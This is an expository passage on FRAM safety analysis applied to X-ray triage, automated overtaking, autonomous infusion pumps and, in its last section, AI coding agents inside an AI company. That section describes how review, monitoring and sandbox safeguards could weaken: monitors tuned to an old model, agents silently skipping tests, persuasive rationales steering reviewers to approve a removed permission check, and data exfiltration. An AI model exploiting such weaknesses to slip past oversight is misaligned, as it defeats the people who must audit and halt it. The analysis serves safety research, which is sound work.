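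A referee objected that the simple examples in an earlier version of Hill and Slater's journal article did not show that the Visualiser could do anything unique. Hill and Slater concede that the kettle problem can be solved directly. The Visualiser is more useful when many equations depend on one another, provided the analyst knows what the equations should be.

### Neuron FRAM

Slater and Hill use the same facility to calculate probabilities of success and failure. They call their version "Neuron FRAM", after a 1943 model of the nerve cell by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In that model a neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold.

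The user first labels each function as human, organisational, technological or AI, and the program fills in a template. Each function needs a probability q that it will fail when called on. Slater and Hill offer typical values from industrial safety, such as 0.1 to 0.5 for an operator who has to intervene. The user can also set a minimum probability that each of the function's aspects must reach before the function fires.

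If A₁ to Aₙ are the probabilities that the required aspects are present, the program calculates the function's probability of success as:

S = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ × (1 − q)

S then becomes the aspect probability for the next function, and so on through the model. The last S is the system's probability of success, and 1 − S is its probability of failure. In a test with four safety barriers, Slater and Hill set the minimum aspect probability at 90 per cent, and the sequence stopped partway because an aspect fell below it.

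This is the AND gate of a fault tree, applied to successes. It treats every aspect as necessary and independent of the others, and both assumptions cause problems in a FRAM model. "To read the scan" receives six couplings. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being present and q is 0.02, the probability of success is 0.95⁶ × 0.98 = 0.72. An analyst who left out the reading rule and the 60-minute limit would get 0.95⁴ × 0.98 = 0.80 for the same department, so a more thorough description makes the system look less safe. The rule and the limit also both come from the same managers' function, so the formula counts a single failure there twice.

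Slater and Hill note that multiplying probabilities of failure instead gives very different figures. For a function with a single aspect that is present 95 per cent of the time and a q of 0.02, the probability of success is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the function fails 6.9 per cent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of failure gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. The first result is right if both things have to work, and the second if they are independent barriers, either of which would prevent the accident. The analyst has to know which arrangement applies before using either figure.

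Neuron FRAM also treats an output as either usable or unusable, so the calculation would omit a network delay within the agreed limit. The method gives engineers the probabilities they ask for, but it loses the detail about timing and precision that distinguishes FRAM from a fault tree.

### What a model's logs can supply

A typical failure rate for "AI" would be a poor guide to the X-ray model, whose performance the hospital can measure. When a referee asked whether the data would be easy to obtain, Hill and Slater replied that the Visualiser can read external databases and live feeds, such as data on hospital beds. Logs from a machine-learning system could replace some of the experts' guesses in the same way. The figures below are invented.

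**Latency** gives the timing distribution. Suppose that of 10,000 images, 9,700 appear in the ranked list within a minute, 290 appear later and 10 never appear. The output is then on time in 97 per cent of cases and missing in 0.1 per cent. An analyst who relied on the runway study's distribution for an "on time" output would instead expect 70 per cent of images to be on time and 5 per cent to be missing.

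The **error rate by type of input** gives the precision distribution. In the earlier review of 1,000 urgent scans, the model ranked 40 too low, or 4 per cent. If 16 of these errors were among 800 scans from fixed machines and 24 were among 200 scans from portable machines, the error rates are 2 and 12 per cent, and the analyst should simulate the two groups separately. The software log is not enough to calculate these rates, because somebody has to decide afterwards which scans were urgent. The analyst could use the radiologists' reports for this, but they may contain mistakes too.

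The **override rate** helps show how much the radiologist damps the model's errors. Staff read 38 of the 40 misranked scans (95 per cent) in time, though some may have been read in time only because the list was short. The overall number of overrides is harder to interpret, because few overrides could mean that the model is accurate or that the radiologist has stopped checking it. The analyst needs to know how often the radiologist overrides the ranking when it is wrong.

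Memorial University's *DynaFRAM*, companion software to the Visualiser, is meant for similar work. Its developers suggest monitoring a system to find out which variations are common and which lead to good or poor outcomes.

Logs contain little data on rare conditions. If the department has never had forty urgent scans at once, someone still has to estimate how the radiologist's return would affect reading on such a night. Logs also go out of date when the developer retrains the model, because its old error rates may no longer apply. The analyst then has to collect new data before running the simulation again, and must again rely on judgement for the precision distribution until enough urgent scans have come through.

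## FRAM studies of automated driving and intensive care

An analyst can score a machine-learning system from its logs only after people have started using it. Two research groups applied FRAM before that point, to tasks that people do now and engineers hope to automate. The tasks are overtaking on a rural road and giving intravenous drugs in intensive care.

### Overtaking on a rural road

*Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic* (Grabbe, Gales and colleagues, 2021) uses FRAM to compare what a person and an automated car contribute to safety when overtaking. Grabbe and colleagues made this comparison because drivers also prevent accidents, and nobody knows how many. Researchers have collected data on crashes but not on the situations that drivers resolve. Grabbe and colleagues therefore reject the argument, often made by supporters of automated driving, that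 taking the driver out of the car would prevent about 90 per cent of crashes because human error causes about 90 per cent of them.

The scenario has four vehicles on a straight, dry road with a speed limit of 100 km/h. A car whose driver is in a hurry follows a slower car doing 80 km/h. Another car is behind, and a line of traffic approaches in the other lane at 100 km/h. Overtaking has five stages: following, swerving out, passing, merging back and settling into the lane. In one version a person drives the overtaking car, and in the other it is a "Level 4" vehicle, which drives itself under certain conditions without needing a person to take over. People drive all the other cars, and the automated car cannot exchange data with them.

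A rough calculation shows why this is hard. If the overtaking car travels at 100 km/h and has to gain 60 metres on a car going 20 km/h slower, passing takes about 11 seconds. In that time, the overtaking car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover about 300 metres, so whoever is driving has to judge a gap of at least 600 metres before pulling out.

### From task lists to 285 functions

The researchers began with work-as-imagined. They took the driving tasks from an existing analysis based on the UK Highway Code, driving manuals and observations on real roads. They turned the logical rules in that analysis ("if", "while" and so on) into couplings.

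The work-as-done data came from ten people who drove the scenario in a simulator, three times in each of the four cars. They thought aloud during the second run, and in the third the researchers stopped the simulation five times to ask what they would do next. The researchers then interviewed them. Two researchers each merged the imagined and observed versions, then combined their results. Finally, seven human factors experts from the automotive field checked the model in group meetings and suggested changes.

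The finished model has 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground, and 799 couplings. An analyst could trace the X-ray model's 18 couplings by hand, but 799 are too many, so the findings depend heavily on a calculated index.

Grabbe and colleagues used the same functions and couplings for the human driver and the automation, and changed only the variability of the overtaking car's functions. This makes the two easy to compare. It also means assuming that automating the car neither adds nor removes tasks.

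### Where the variability scores came from

The evidence for the two drivers was very different:

| | Human driver | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | 30 people in a simulator, giving 90 runs for each car's position | None |
| Ratings | 30 drivers, 15 for each of two questionnaires | 12 experts, 6 for each of two questionnaires |
| What each person gave for a function | How often they perform it too early, on time, and so on, in per cent | The single most likely category |

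In the simulator, the researchers recorded the driving and tracked where drivers looked. They could reliably score only a few functions from this, mainly actions such as staying in lane. For most perception and judgement, they had to rely on drivers' self-reports. They had no public data on how automated cars perform each task, so they asked specialists, most of them from the German car industry, to consider current systems and short-term developments.

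The scoring adapts the scheme that Patriarca and colleagues used for runways. An output scores 1 for timing if it is on time, 2 if too early, 4 if too late and 5 if it never comes. For precision it scores 1 if precise, 3 if acceptable and 5 if imprecise. Where Patriarca and colleagues drew random values, Grabbe and colleagues took averages. Suppose drivers perform a function on time in 90 per cent of cases and too late in 10 per cent, precisely in 20 per cent and acceptably in 80 per cent. Then:

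- timing score = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3
- precision score = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6
- output variability = 1.3 × 2.6 = 3.38

The researchers also averaged the factors for each coupling. They set the factor at 0.5 for an output that is on time or precise, 1 for an acceptable one, and 2 for one that is late, missing or imprecise. The factor for an early output depends on which aspect it supplies. In the example, the timing factor is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 and the precision factor is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. The coupling's variability, CV, is therefore 3.38 × 0.65 × 0.9, or about 2.

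The next step allows for a function's position in the network. For a function f, the index is:

OFCV(f) = the sum of CV × WaU × WaD over all couplings into and out of f

OFCV stands for "overall functional coupling variability". WaU and WaD are weights for the coupling's upstream and downstream functions. Each weight combines eight measures, including the number of links a function has, its links to other vehicles and its part in feedback loops. Adding up the index for all functions gives the "global system variability".

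This weighting addresses a weakness of the runway index, which scored each coupling separately. But Grabbe and colleagues themselves chose how much weight to give each of the eight measures, such as 4 for the number of links and 1 for feedback loops, and they say these weights still need empirical validation. Some of the measures also use CV, so variability enters the index more than once. In the published formulas, a higher CV raises a function's score on one measure of centrality but lowers it on another. Like the runway index, the total cannot be used to predict the number of accidents.

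### Results for the driver and the automation

| | Human driver | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Functions ranked as risks | 23 | 22 |
| Functions with high variability | 5 | 25 |
| Share of functions classed as critical | 19% | 26% |
| Main types among the ranked risks | Actions and whole manoeuvres; one-fifth cognition, no perception | About two-thirds perception and cognition |

"High" variability means more than 30 per cent of the maximum. A function is critical if either its variability or its influence in the network is high and the other is at least medium. The number of ranked risks depends partly on where the researchers chose to cut the list. They sorted the functions by OFCV and looked for a bend in the curve. The first bend would have left only five functions for the human driver, so they used the third to study more.

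Ten functions stood out for both the human driver and automation, including judging whether it is safe to overtake, overtaking and merging back. Keeping a safe distance from the car in front and following it stood out only for the human driver, and observing oncoming traffic only for automation.

Unlike a list of weak skills, the couplings give a reason for these rankings. In the automated version, observing oncoming traffic has couplings from six functions and to eleven. Five of those eleven happen at the same time as the observation, including assessing the road and the gap ahead of the slower car. Most of the five are highly variable, and all feed into the decision about whether overtaking is safe. An error about oncoming traffic could therefore coincide with other errors that affect the same decision.

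When a person drives, the output of keeping a safe distance feeds into twelve functions, nine of which belong to the car behind. The driver of that car can reduce the variation by leaving more room. Analysts using Safety-II look for this kind of adjustment, which a test of the overtaking car alone would not include.

Grabbe and colleagues compared their results with published accident data. Passing was the most variable stage in the model for both drivers, and it accounts for 48 per cent of overtaking accidents. Overtaking despite oncoming traffic is the leading cause of fatal overtaking accidents on rural roads, at 42 per cent, and errors in merging back cause 14 per cent. The functions for these two causes have a strong influence in the model but low variability for the human driver, which the researchers interpret as meaning that errors are rare but serious. The second most common cause,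 at 19 per cent, is overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear, but the functions for it did not rank as risks for the human driver. The model therefore matches the accident data only partly, and the researchers made the comparison after they had the results. In their later simulator test, the model predicted changes in behaviour only to a limited extent.

### Why they preferred shared control

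Automated overtaking had higher global variability than human overtaking, with the largest gap in the stage where the car follows the vehicle ahead. Grabbe and colleagues therefore advise against automating the whole manoeuvre. They assigned each of the overtaking car's functions to the driver, the automation or both, depending mainly on which had lower variability and a less harmful influence on the rest of the system.

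Under this plan, the person would decide whether to overtake and carry out the pass. The automation would follow the slower car, move into position and complete the manoeuvre. The person would do most of the perceiving and judging, while the automation would do most of the acting. They would share 12 per cent of the functions. This arrangement resembles Hollnagel and Woods's joint cognitive system.

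Such a fixed division is unlikely to suit every road or every driver. The researchers therefore recommend that future systems use "adaptive automation", in which the division changes with the situation and the driver's performance. They did not calculate how an adaptive system would behave, and they list reasons why it might not work as well as hoped. Drivers have little training and could be confused about who is doing what. Splitting up a well-practised task may lose information at each handover. People also change their behaviour in response to technology, as when drivers with better brakes go faster.

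For the doctoral thesis *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (2024), which Hollnagel helped to examine, Grabbe reran the model with five combinations of drivers. In the first, people drove all four cars. In the others, the overtaking car, the oncoming car or both were automated, or the overtaking car had shared control. Shared control was the most stable combination, and automating both cars was the least stable. Some effects depended on the combination. If the overtaking car was already automated, automating the oncoming car as well made the passing stage much more variable but the following stage less variable.

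The good result for shared control is weak evidence. Grabbe and colleagues divided the functions by comparing the person and the automation on each one, so a system that gives most functions to the better performer should score well in the same model. The model also has no function such as "to tell the driver that the car is handing over". Grabbe calls the combination of person and automation a theoretical consideration, because real shared control would probably add functions and couplings and change the existing scores.

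### How much depends on the experts' ratings

The comparison rates human drivers above the automation on perception and judgement, where most of the human data are drivers' opinions of themselves, and below it on actions, the main area in which the researchers could measure human performance. People may well overlook their own lapses of attention, and Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that drivers have limited awareness of their limits. The reliance on self-reports could partly explain the finding that no perception task is a major risk for human drivers.

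The two questionnaires also measured different things. Drivers estimated how often they were late, whereas each automation expert picked one category, and the researchers treated the spread of the experts' answers as variation in performance. Suppose all six experts rate an output "acceptable" for precision and "on time". The coupling scores 1 × 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If one of the six chooses "too late" instead, the average timing score rises to 1.5 and the timing factor to 0.75. The coupling then scores 1.5 × 3 × 0.75 × 1 = 3.4, so one expert's disagreement more than doubles the automation's calculated variability.

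The same procedure can also understate the automation's variability. If all six experts believe that the automation is late one time in ten, each will choose "on time" as the most likely category, and the coupling will score 1.5. A group of drivers who are late equally often will report 90 per cent on time and 10 per cent late, and their coupling will score 1.3 × 3 × 0.65 × 1 = 2.5. Without the experts' estimates of frequency, nobody can tell which error is larger.

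The ratings are also old. The journal received the manuscript in August 2021, when the researchers wrote that Level 4 vehicles had no approval and were only making test drives in California. In the thesis, Grabbe describes a Waymo robotaxi service that carries passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco with no safety driver in the car, although remote operators can intervene. But the thesis uses the same expert ratings as the paper. The service's success does not refute the ratings for overtaking, because city driving does not show that a robotaxi can judge a 600-metre gap on a country road. Still, this progress means that anyone choosing a design now should collect new ratings.

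Such an update would leave much of the model unchanged. The overtaking car still has to observe oncoming traffic, and that information still affects the decision to pull out. A team could keep the map of functions, replace the experts' votes with measurements from test drives, and run the calculation again. Grabbe and colleagues also leave room for their advice to change, since they recommend keeping people involved until reliable full automation exists.

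They also propose using the risk functions to decide what to test first. Developers face an "approval trap" because showing that an automated car rarely crashes takes an impractical amount of test driving. If a car cannot observe oncoming traffic reliably, its developers can reject it for this manoeuvre without further trials. This is a sensible way to find unsuitable cars early, but passing the tests would be much weaker evidence that a car is safe, because the list of risks comes from one scenario on a straight road in good weather.

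### Preparing for autonomous infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Patients in intensive care can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once, and nurses make many of the checks and adjustments by hand. Researchers have estimated that the British National Health Service (NHS) has 237 million medication errors a year, and that errors in giving a drug are five times as likely with intravenous doses as with other doses. A pump that checks the drug and adjusts the rate automatically might prevent some of these errors.

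The SAM project examined how to assure the safety of such pumps in an English intensive care unit. According to the University of York's project page, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the researchers focused on the clinical system rather than the technology alone. They used four scenarios with different levels of automation to explore how people thought about risk, handover and accident investigation.

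For interviews about the pumps, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, described one case, a 68-year-old diabetic patient with sepsis who needs insulin. They set out three levels of technology:

- **Manual.** The nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, including the patient's identity and the prescription, then programs and starts the pump. She reviews blood sugar results regularly and changes the rate when the clinical protocol requires it.
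- **Automated.** The system makes the checks by barcode. If everything matches, the pump programs itself and starts without further confirmation. It asks the nurse to intervene only if something in the patient's record, such as a steroid prescription, may make the standard protocol ineffective.
- **Autonomous.** The system also chooses the protocol. It measures blood sugar continuously and adjusts the insulin within preset limits, sometimes before the level has changed much.

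The last step moves a whole feedback loop from the nurse to the machine. The SAM team used FRAM to find out what the nurses' work involved before anyone changed it.

### What nurses adjust

For *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues built the model in roughly monthly meetings between September 2018 and May 2019. The team included people from nursing, medicine, pharmacy, safety, IT and human factors. The clinicians showed the others the process on the unit and demonstrated the pumps. Each patient normally had one nurse. Staff used paper prescription charts, and the pumps already contained a library of drugs with dose limits.

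The model has 38 functions, which cover ordering a drug, preparing it, dealing with the patient, giving the infusion, double-checking, and monitoring and recording. It also includes whatever else the nurse, the doctor and the patient are doing at the time. Furniss and colleagues looked for contradictions in the work, such as two rules that conflict or more demand than the staff can meet, and described how people cope with them. They treated the resulting variation as neither good nor bad in itself, and they did not assign scores.

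Drug ordering, for example, varies with the situation. Ideally, the nurse has a complete written prescription. In an emergency, the doctor may give a verbal order while treating the patient, such as when inserting a line into a large vein, and write the prescription afterwards. Sometimes the nurse anticipates what the patient needs and prompts the doctor. A verbal order is faster, but a written one gives the nurse details to check and leaves a record. The unit needs both, so a manager cannot remove the variation by declaring one wrong.

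The automated pump starts when the barcodes match the prescription, but in an emergency there may not be a written prescription yet. The designers could add an override, or doctors could start entering a quick order on a screen while they treat the patient. Either choice creates a new function with its own variability.

Furniss and colleagues also found that nurses prioritised some drugs over others, double-checked with different degrees of thoroughness, and sometimes used a vein where the skin showed early signs of infection. Using such a vein can be reasonable, because a patient on many infusions may have few usable veins and delaying a drug has risks too. An autonomous insulin pump would adjust the dose to the blood sugar level without taking this trade-off into account. A nurse who no longer comes to the bedside to change the insulin rate may also take longer to notice the infection.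 The team did not test this possibility, but an analyst could trace it through the couplings between adjusting the infusion and observing the patient.

An obvious weakness of the FRAM evidence is that the clinicians who described the work were members of the project team, and the unit recruited no other staff as research subjects. These clinicians knew the work well, but they may have taken some adjustments for granted or described habits particular to their own colleagues and shifts. Furniss and colleagues also do not count how often nurses made each adjustment, so a developer can use the findings as a list of situations to design for, but not to estimate how often they occur.

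### The other two methods

The SAM team applied three methods to the pumps, including FRAM and SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach). An analyst using SHERPA asks how someone could get each step of a task wrong, for example by leaving it out or by doing the right thing to the wrong object. On this unit, that could mean skipping the identity check or programming the pump next to the intended one.

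Furniss and colleagues deliberately left such errors out of the FRAM analysis. They accept that errors are part of the whole picture, but feared that listing them would lead the team back to "find and fix" thinking. SHERPA covered the errors they left out. A hospital that used only their FRAM analysis would learn why nurses sometimes start a drug before the prescription exists, but could miss the risk of programming the wrong pump.

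The team also studied the pumps using the SMART approach of NHS Digital, which was then responsible for the health service's IT systems. This approach came from the health service's own digital safety work, and the other two methods came from human factors. The University of York reports the project's results without saying which method produced which finding, so it is hard to judge how much each method added.

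### Interviews and recommendations

Sujan and colleagues interviewed 4 patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 regulators between May and November 2019. People in all four groups thought AI could reduce errors, because a machine does not get tired or distracted. Some patients and staff were positive about technology in general, but their confidence was not always based on knowledge of the pump. One patient said people tend to accept a change if the NHS tells them it is safe.

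The researchers warn that the hope of removing human error through automation is too simple, as experience in other industries has shown. Grabbe and colleagues raise the same objection about cars. Trust in the hospital can also make the problem worse, since patients who assume it has checked everything have less reason to ask questions.

SAM ended with six recommendations:

1. Developers should consider the patient's experience and the effect on the relationship between patients and clinicians.
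2. Hospitals that adopt autonomous systems should train clinicians to keep their core skills and to understand the limits of AI.
3. Health care providers should consider creating specialist AI roles.
4. Analysts should look for hazards in the whole clinical pathway or system.
5. Developers should design for situation awareness (knowing what is going on), for handover between clinicians and machines, and for variability in human performance.
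6. Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up an integrated framework for governing the safety of AI in health care.

The fourth and fifth recommendations follow from the FRAM work. For example, designing for variability could mean deciding how the pump should handle a verbal order. The first fits the interviews better, and the sixth is mainly about institutions. The recommendations are reasonable, but general enough that an experienced human factors specialist might have written most of them without a model of 38 functions. FRAM contributed most to the detailed findings about one unit, which are also the hardest to transfer to another hospital.

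### Automation as imagined

Both groups studied how people actually work, which Safety-II calls work-as-done, but compared or combined it with automation as people imagined it would work, or work-as-imagined. Grabbe and colleagues relied on experts' expectations of an automated car, and the SAM team relied on descriptions of a pump. Neither group observed a mature learning system in everyday use, with its faults, updates and workarounds.

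Grabbe and colleagues filled in the missing half with numerical ratings, which let them rank functions and recommend who should perform each one, but the ranking can change when the ratings do. Furniss and colleagues did not rank functions. Their account of verbal orders does not depend on how well pumps worked in 2019, and it will stay useful for as long as doctors give verbal orders, but a hospital cannot use it to decide whether the nurse or the pump should control the insulin.

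Early studies like these record how staff work before a hospital installs the pumps and changes its staffing. Afterwards, nobody can observe the old work, and some of the adjustments will have gone. A hospital could use its earlier FRAM model as a baseline and repeat the interviews a year after installation to find out how staff start an urgent drug without a prescription, who notices an infected vein, and which new tasks (such as dealing with a faulty blood sugar sensor) are missing from the old model.

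Studies that don't use FRAM need such follow-up too. Sujan and colleagues note that regulators in Europe and the United States approved more than 200 medical devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2020, yet developers had tested most health care AI only on past data. The few trials in real clinics generally found smaller improvements when people and AI worked together than those tests had suggested. A FRAM model made before installation could help explain such a shortfall if researchers return after installation to see which couplings have changed.

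## FRAM applied to an AI coding agent, and the assumptions AI breaks

The FRAM studies of overtaking and infusion pumps described work that people did and that machines might later take over. AI companies already use agents to write their own software. Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś use FRAM to model this arrangement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a workshop paper that also applies STPA. They ask whether a company could lose control of its agents even if every safeguard works as designed.

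They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment, in time to prevent serious harm. Ordinary software bugs count only if they could contribute to this.

The company in the model is generic. Carlucci and his co-authors reconstructed it from laws, research on controlling AI, and safety documents published by AI companies. They do not claim that any real company works exactly this way. The modelled company starts with reasonable safeguards. People review code before it joins the shared codebase, an automated monitor checks the agents' sessions, and at least some agents run in a "sandbox", a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.

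### Six functions in a generic AI company

The model has four foreground functions:

| Function and performer | Input | Output | Resource | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent (developer) | Code changes and rationale | Task prompt; approvals during the session; pull request | – | Coding standards; security training |
| To generate and execute code changes (agent) | Task prompt; codebase | Code changes and rationale; session logs | Computing budget; file and network access | Approvals; system prompt; permissions and sandbox settings |
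| To integrate changes into the codebase (automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer) | Pull request | Deployed code; codebase | – | Review requirements and test settings; risk score |
| To monitor agent activity (automated monitor, human analyst) | Session logs; deployed code | Risk score | Detection and logging infrastructure | Alert thresholds; escalation criteria |

A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review. The rationale is the agent's written explanation of its changes, and the system prompt contains the model's standing instructions.

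In the two background functions, platform engineers provide infrastructure and computing power, and the safety and security teams and the company's leaders set policies, permissions and constraints. The table yields 18 couplings, as many as in the X-ray model and few enough for an analyst to trace by hand.

Carlucci and colleagues base their analysis on three features of this structure. One is that information from several functions meets at integration, where the reviewer decides whether to accept or reject the change. The reviewer receives the developer's pull request, which contains the agent's code and rationale, and should also consider the review requirements and the monitor's risk score. The paper calls these four independent sources, but only the review requirements are independent of the agent. The agent wrote the code and the rationale, the developer is vouching for the agent's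 work, and the monitor calculates its score largely from the agent's session logs.

The policy function supplies seven of the 18 couplings and affects all four foreground functions. If the people who set policy become more lenient, every safeguard weakens at the same time.

Finally, monitoring happens after the agent's session has ended. The paper cites a review delay of 30 minutes at OpenAI. If a human reviewer accepts a pull request 10 minutes after the session, a risk score that takes 30 minutes arrives 20 minutes too late to affect the decision, though the company can still undo the change.

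### Four ways the safeguards could weaken

Carlucci and colleagues looked for resonance by asking what would happen if several upstream functions were merely acceptable at the same time. They identified four patterns.

**Correlated control drift** takes weeks or months. Developers accumulate exceptions to the agent's permissions. Analysts delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the number of pull requests grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but they all reduce the margin of safety. They also respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and the annoyance of false alarms.

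Suppose permissions, review and monitoring each miss one harmful change in ten, independently. Together they miss 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If each drifts until it misses two in ten, together they miss 8 in 1,000. Someone who checks only one safeguard will find that its misses have doubled, while the company's risk has risen eightfold. This is the drift Rasmussen described, happening to several safeguards at once.

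The FRAM model omits two things that this pattern depends on. The policy function has only outputs, so no coupling shows how false alarms or developers' complaints reach the people who set the thresholds. Carlucci and colleagues say they promote the function to the foreground for this pattern, but their table gives it no inputs. They also leave out reviewers' time because they class it as always available, even though a growing number of pull requests compete for it in this pattern. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and the number of pull requests rises from 200 to 600, the time for each falls from 30 minutes to 10. An analyst inside a real company should add both the feedback to the policy function and the limit on reviewers' time.

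**Model-swap discontinuity** happens overnight, when the company upgrades the model and the agent's behaviour changes but the monitor still has rules and thresholds tuned to the old model. This could happen if staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or updating the monitors. Suppose the old model usually wrote a note when it skipped a test, and a monitoring rule searches for those notes. If the new model skips tests without writing notes, the alerts stop, and the analysts may think the agent has improved.

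**Codebase saturation** comes from a loop in the FRAM model. The agent writes code, the developer submits it, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads it as context for its next task. The agent also writes tests and documentation, which reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias will gradually enter the tests meant to catch it.

The speed of this process depends on how quickly the code turns over. Suppose people wrote all of a company's code, and from now on the company replaces 5 per cent of it each month, with agents writing 80 per cent of the new code. After n months, the share that agents wrote is:

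0.8 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

This is 37 per cent after one year and 67 per cent after three. The figures don't measure quality, and the loop does harm only if the agent's errors have something in common. There is some evidence that they do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which tests written by language models reflected the errors of the model that wrote them and neglected the more varied mistakes people make.

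**Rationale-anchored review** arises because the reviewer receives the agent's code and its explanation together. Suppose the agent removes a permission check and explains that another part of the program already does the same check. A reviewer who reads this first will probably look for the other check, find it, and approve the change. If she started with the code, she might ask who could now get in, and notice that the other check does not cover contractors. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the explanation can influence even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, but they do not measure how strong the influence is. Hiding the rationale would also have a drawback, because a good explanation helps a reviewer find real problems.

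Only control drift clearly fits Hollnagel's definition of functional resonance, in which several approximate adjustments coincide. A model swap is one large change that the rest of the system has not adapted to, saturation is a feedback loop, and a single misleading explanation can make an anchored review go wrong. The FRAM diagram still helps with the other three because an analyst can follow the couplings to see which functions they affect. But a company could find the model-swap problem with a checklist of what to retest after an upgrade.

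### Discarded patterns and figures for auditors

Carlucci and colleagues also report two patterns that they discarded. In one, an agent would smuggle out data through the side effects of its work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. In the other, the infrastructure behind the safeguards would decay, which they found to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. Analysts seldom publish discarded patterns, but these are useful because they show that the method does not turn every worry into a finding. But the paper gives no explicit test for keeping or dropping a pattern, so another team might have made different choices.

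A language model helped to identify the couplings and suggested candidate patterns. The researchers warn that this can skew which patterns an analyst considers, and they describe their results as a possibly incomplete set of candidates. A particular risk is that a language model might miss the same weaknesses when analysing a coding agent as when writing code. People who had not seen the model's suggestions could draw up their own list to check for this.

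The researchers do not rank the four patterns, because estimates of likelihood and severity would require incident histories and workload figures that only the companies have. They want companies to give auditors such data periodically, including:

- monitoring coverage, and the time between an alert and an intervention
- the number of pull requests from agents compared with reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews
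- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules

The researchers argue that an auditor can learn from a published safety framework that a control exists, but not whether people have kept it properly adjusted. They recommend giving the public aggregate or redacted figures and giving a designated auditor the full data in confidence, because an attacker could exploit details such as a list of sandbox exceptions.

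These figures would be most useful for detecting drift. A low score for sampled reviews could equally come from anchoring or overwork. None of the figures shows how many of the tests the agents wrote, so an auditor concerned about codebase saturation would have to ask for that number separately.

### Technology that varies like a person

To apply FRAM to the agent, the researchers had to override Hollnagel's default assumption that technology hardly varies. On this view, a technological function's variability, if it has any, stays hidden under normal conditions, whereas people's variability shows unless conditions are ideal. A paper in the workshop proceedings edited by Macedo and Pierce presents an earlier FRAM model of code review and takes a similar view, that human activities often depart further from the plan than technological ones do.

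The online FRAM glossary goes further with its "bimodal principle", which holds that a technological component either works or has failed. The glossary acknowledges that software can freeze or drift, but attributes this to the complexity of the whole system and still treats each component as bimodal. A coding agent does not fit this description, because it can write code that runs, passes every test and is nearly right, but omits a permission check.

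The output of a learned function can vary for at least five reasons.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A model's behaviour is hard to predict on inputs quite different from its training examples. A task that looks routine to a developer may involve an in-house tool that was not in the training data. This makes Hollnagel's condition difficult to apply, since nobody can list the normal conditions for such a function. A person often notices when a situation is unfamiliar. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper in favour of replacing human reviewers with agents, concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a language model may approve the change without comment.

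**Sampling.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random. A small difference early in a session can lead the agent to edit a different file. If an agent succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time, the probability that two independent runs both succeed or both fail is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions, order of actions and cost. The actions and their order matter for monitoring because two successful runs may use different commands, only one of which triggers an alert.

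**Prompts** vary between developers, from a single line to a precise task with security limits. Their wording also affects AI reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used three styles of prompt to test how well five models judged whether code met its requirements. Asking a model to explain its verdict or propose a fix could make it more likely to criticise correct code or to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation.

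An agent acts on what its tools return. A slow network, an out-of-date file or a test that fails at random can change what the agent does, even if the model and the prompt are the same.

**Updates.** A new version of the model can change all of this behaviour at once, as in the model-swap pattern.

Carlucci and colleagues say the agent's variability resembles a person's because it is frequent, large and dependent on context. But the agent works at machine speed and lacks the social accountability and situational awareness that limit people's variability. They suggest extending FRAM to cover functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human.

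FRAM's assumption about technology is only a default, so an analyst can override it without undermining the method. Measuring the agent's outputs on different kinds of task would help her more than adding a new category, because the label "varies like a person" does not identify which tasks the agent gets wrong. The hospital could likewise measure its ranking model separately for fixed and portable machines.

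### Why copies of one model fail together

Dependence between functions is harder to fit into FRAM than variability within one function. In a FRAM model, variability spreads along couplings, but two copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of task even if they never exchange information, because they have the same parameters. Two radiologists, by contrast, will usually misread different scans, even if both are tired on the same evening.

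Sampling makes the copies differ somewhat, but it does not make them independent. Let q be the probability that one copy fails on a particular task. The value of q varies between tasks. If two copies attempt the same task with separate random draws, the probability that both fail, averaged over all tasks, is:

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

E[q] is the average failure rate, and Var(q) measures how much the rate varies between tasks. Suppose each copy fails 90 per cent of the time on one task in ten and 1 per cent of the time on the rest, so the average failure rate is 9.9 per cent. If the failures were independent, both copies would fail on about 1 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure is 8.1 per cent. A second copy therefore catches less than a fifth of the first one's failures.

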